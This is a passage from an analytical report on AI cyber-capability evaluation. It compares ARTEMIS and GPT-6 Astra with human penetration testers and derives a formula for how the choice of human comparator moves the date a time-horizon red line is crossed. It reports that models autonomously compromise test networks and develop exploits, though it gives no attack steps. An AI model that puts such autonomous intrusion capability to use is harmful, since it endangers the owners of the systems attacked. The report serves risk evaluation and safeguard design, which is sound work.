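The table compares A2, the stronger version of ARTEMIS, and GPT-6 Astra with each comparator.

| Comparator | ARTEMIS A2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median professional | Better, 95.2 points to 59.0 | Probably better, but no direct test |
| Best professional | Worse, 95.2 points to 111.4 | Unknown |
| Ten professionals, pooled | Much worse, 9 flaws to 49 | Unknown |
| Professional's cost per hour | About equal, $59 to $60 | Cheaper, about $10 on Zero Energy |
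| Organised team | Unknown | Unknown |
| State unit | Unknown | Unknown, with no evidence of a match |
| Existing automated tools | Probably better on 4 of 9 findings, but no scanner run | Almost certainly better at developing exploits, but no direct test |

Astra is probably better than the median professional, but this is an inference. A2 beat the median professional using models from 2025, and Astra is a much stronger model that has broken into a better-protected network. However, Astra did so under different rules, and the professionals in the ARTEMIS contest had only ten hours.

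Astra's advantage over existing tools is clearer, because those tools rarely develop exploits for new flaws. But running scripted attack software on Zero Energy would show whether the router error had made the range easy for ordinary tools.

Whether Astra has crossed a red line depends on what a "hardened" system has to resist. Astra has clearly crossed it if such a system only has to resist automated tools, and probably has if it has to resist a lone professional. No published comparison settles the question for an organised team or a state unit.

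OpenAI's decision was still sensible. Astra could already produce serious exploits without a person guiding each step, and waiting for a contest with a red team would have delayed the safeguards. AISI's later result also supports the Critical rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. But the rating does not show that Astra performs at the level of a team or a state.

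### How far the comparator moves a crossing date

For a threshold based on time horizons, it is possible to calculate how much the choice of comparator matters. Suppose a model's horizon is now *h* hours, horizons double every *D* months, and the red line is at *L* hours. After *t* months, the best model's horizon will be:

*h × 2^(t ÷ D)*

Setting this equal to *L* gives the time until a model crosses the line:

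*t = D × log₂(L ÷ h)*

Now suppose evaluators use a slower comparator, who takes *k* times as long on every task. The model solves the same tasks as before, but each task now counts as *k* times longer, so the horizon is *k × h*. The time until the crossing becomes:

*t = D × log₂(L ÷ (k × h)) = D × log₂(L ÷ h) − D × log₂ k*

The difference between the two dates is therefore:

*months earlier = D × log₂ k*

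For example, suppose the red line is a horizon of eight hours, and a model's horizon is two hours when evaluators time specialists. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model will reach the line in two doublings, or 9.4 months. But if newcomers take four times as long as specialists, the current model's horizon is already eight hours when evaluators time newcomers, so switching to newcomers moves the crossing 9.4 months earlier.

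Comparing the system with slower people therefore triggers safeguards sooner, because the threshold is a fixed number of hours and slower people take more hours to do the same work.

The next table applies the formula to differences between comparators discussed earlier. The contest is the invented one with 100 teams, in which the typical team takes four hours and the fastest takes 42 minutes.

| Slower and faster comparator | *k* | Doubling time | Crossing moves earlier by |
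|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's revised and original estimates for "The Last Ones" | 1.4 | 4.7 months | 2.4 months |
| Contractors and maintainers, low end | 5 | 3.6 months | 8.4 months |
| Contractors and maintainers, high end | 18 | 3.6 months | 15 months |
| Typical and fastest contest teams | 5.7 | 4.7 months | 11.8 months |

The first row assumes that evaluators would revise all their human times by the same proportion as for that one range.

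#### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that *k* is the same for every task, but newcomers may lose more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose they take twice as long as specialists on tasks that take specialists one hour, rising smoothly to four times as long on tasks that take specialists eight hours. The red line is at eight hours of newcomer time, so the shift depends on the ratio for tasks that take newcomers eight hours. Specialists would finish those tasks in about 2.8 hours, so *k* is about 2.8 and the shift is about seven months instead of 9.4.

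In that example, the measured pace of progress would also depend on the comparator. Horizons would double every 4.7 months when measured against specialists but about every 3.5 months when measured against newcomers.

*k* is undefined for a task that one group can't do at all, such as breaking into the older server that only ARTEMIS entered. Leaving such tasks out makes the groups look more similar than they are.

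The doubling time also has to stay constant until the later crossing date. AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which reduces the shift from 16 months to 9.4 when *k* = 4. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the 4.7-month figure for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the threshold would need to use the same conditions.

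Capability jumps with each release rather than rising smoothly. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, completed it in every uninterrupted run. A jump like that could take a developer past two red lines at once, even if the formula put them nine months apart.

For teams, *k* also depends on how evaluators count hours. If four people finish in one hour a job that takes one person four hours, *k* is 4 in elapsed time but 1 in person-hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a *k* of 4 moves the crossing by 9.4 months, while a *k* of 1 doesn't move it. A threshold set in hours should specify whether it means elapsed time or person-hours.

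The formula can also show how accurate the human times need to be. Suppose a developer needs four months to build new safeguards and starts work four months before it expects to cross the line. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would lose all of that time if its human times were too short by a factor of about 1.8.
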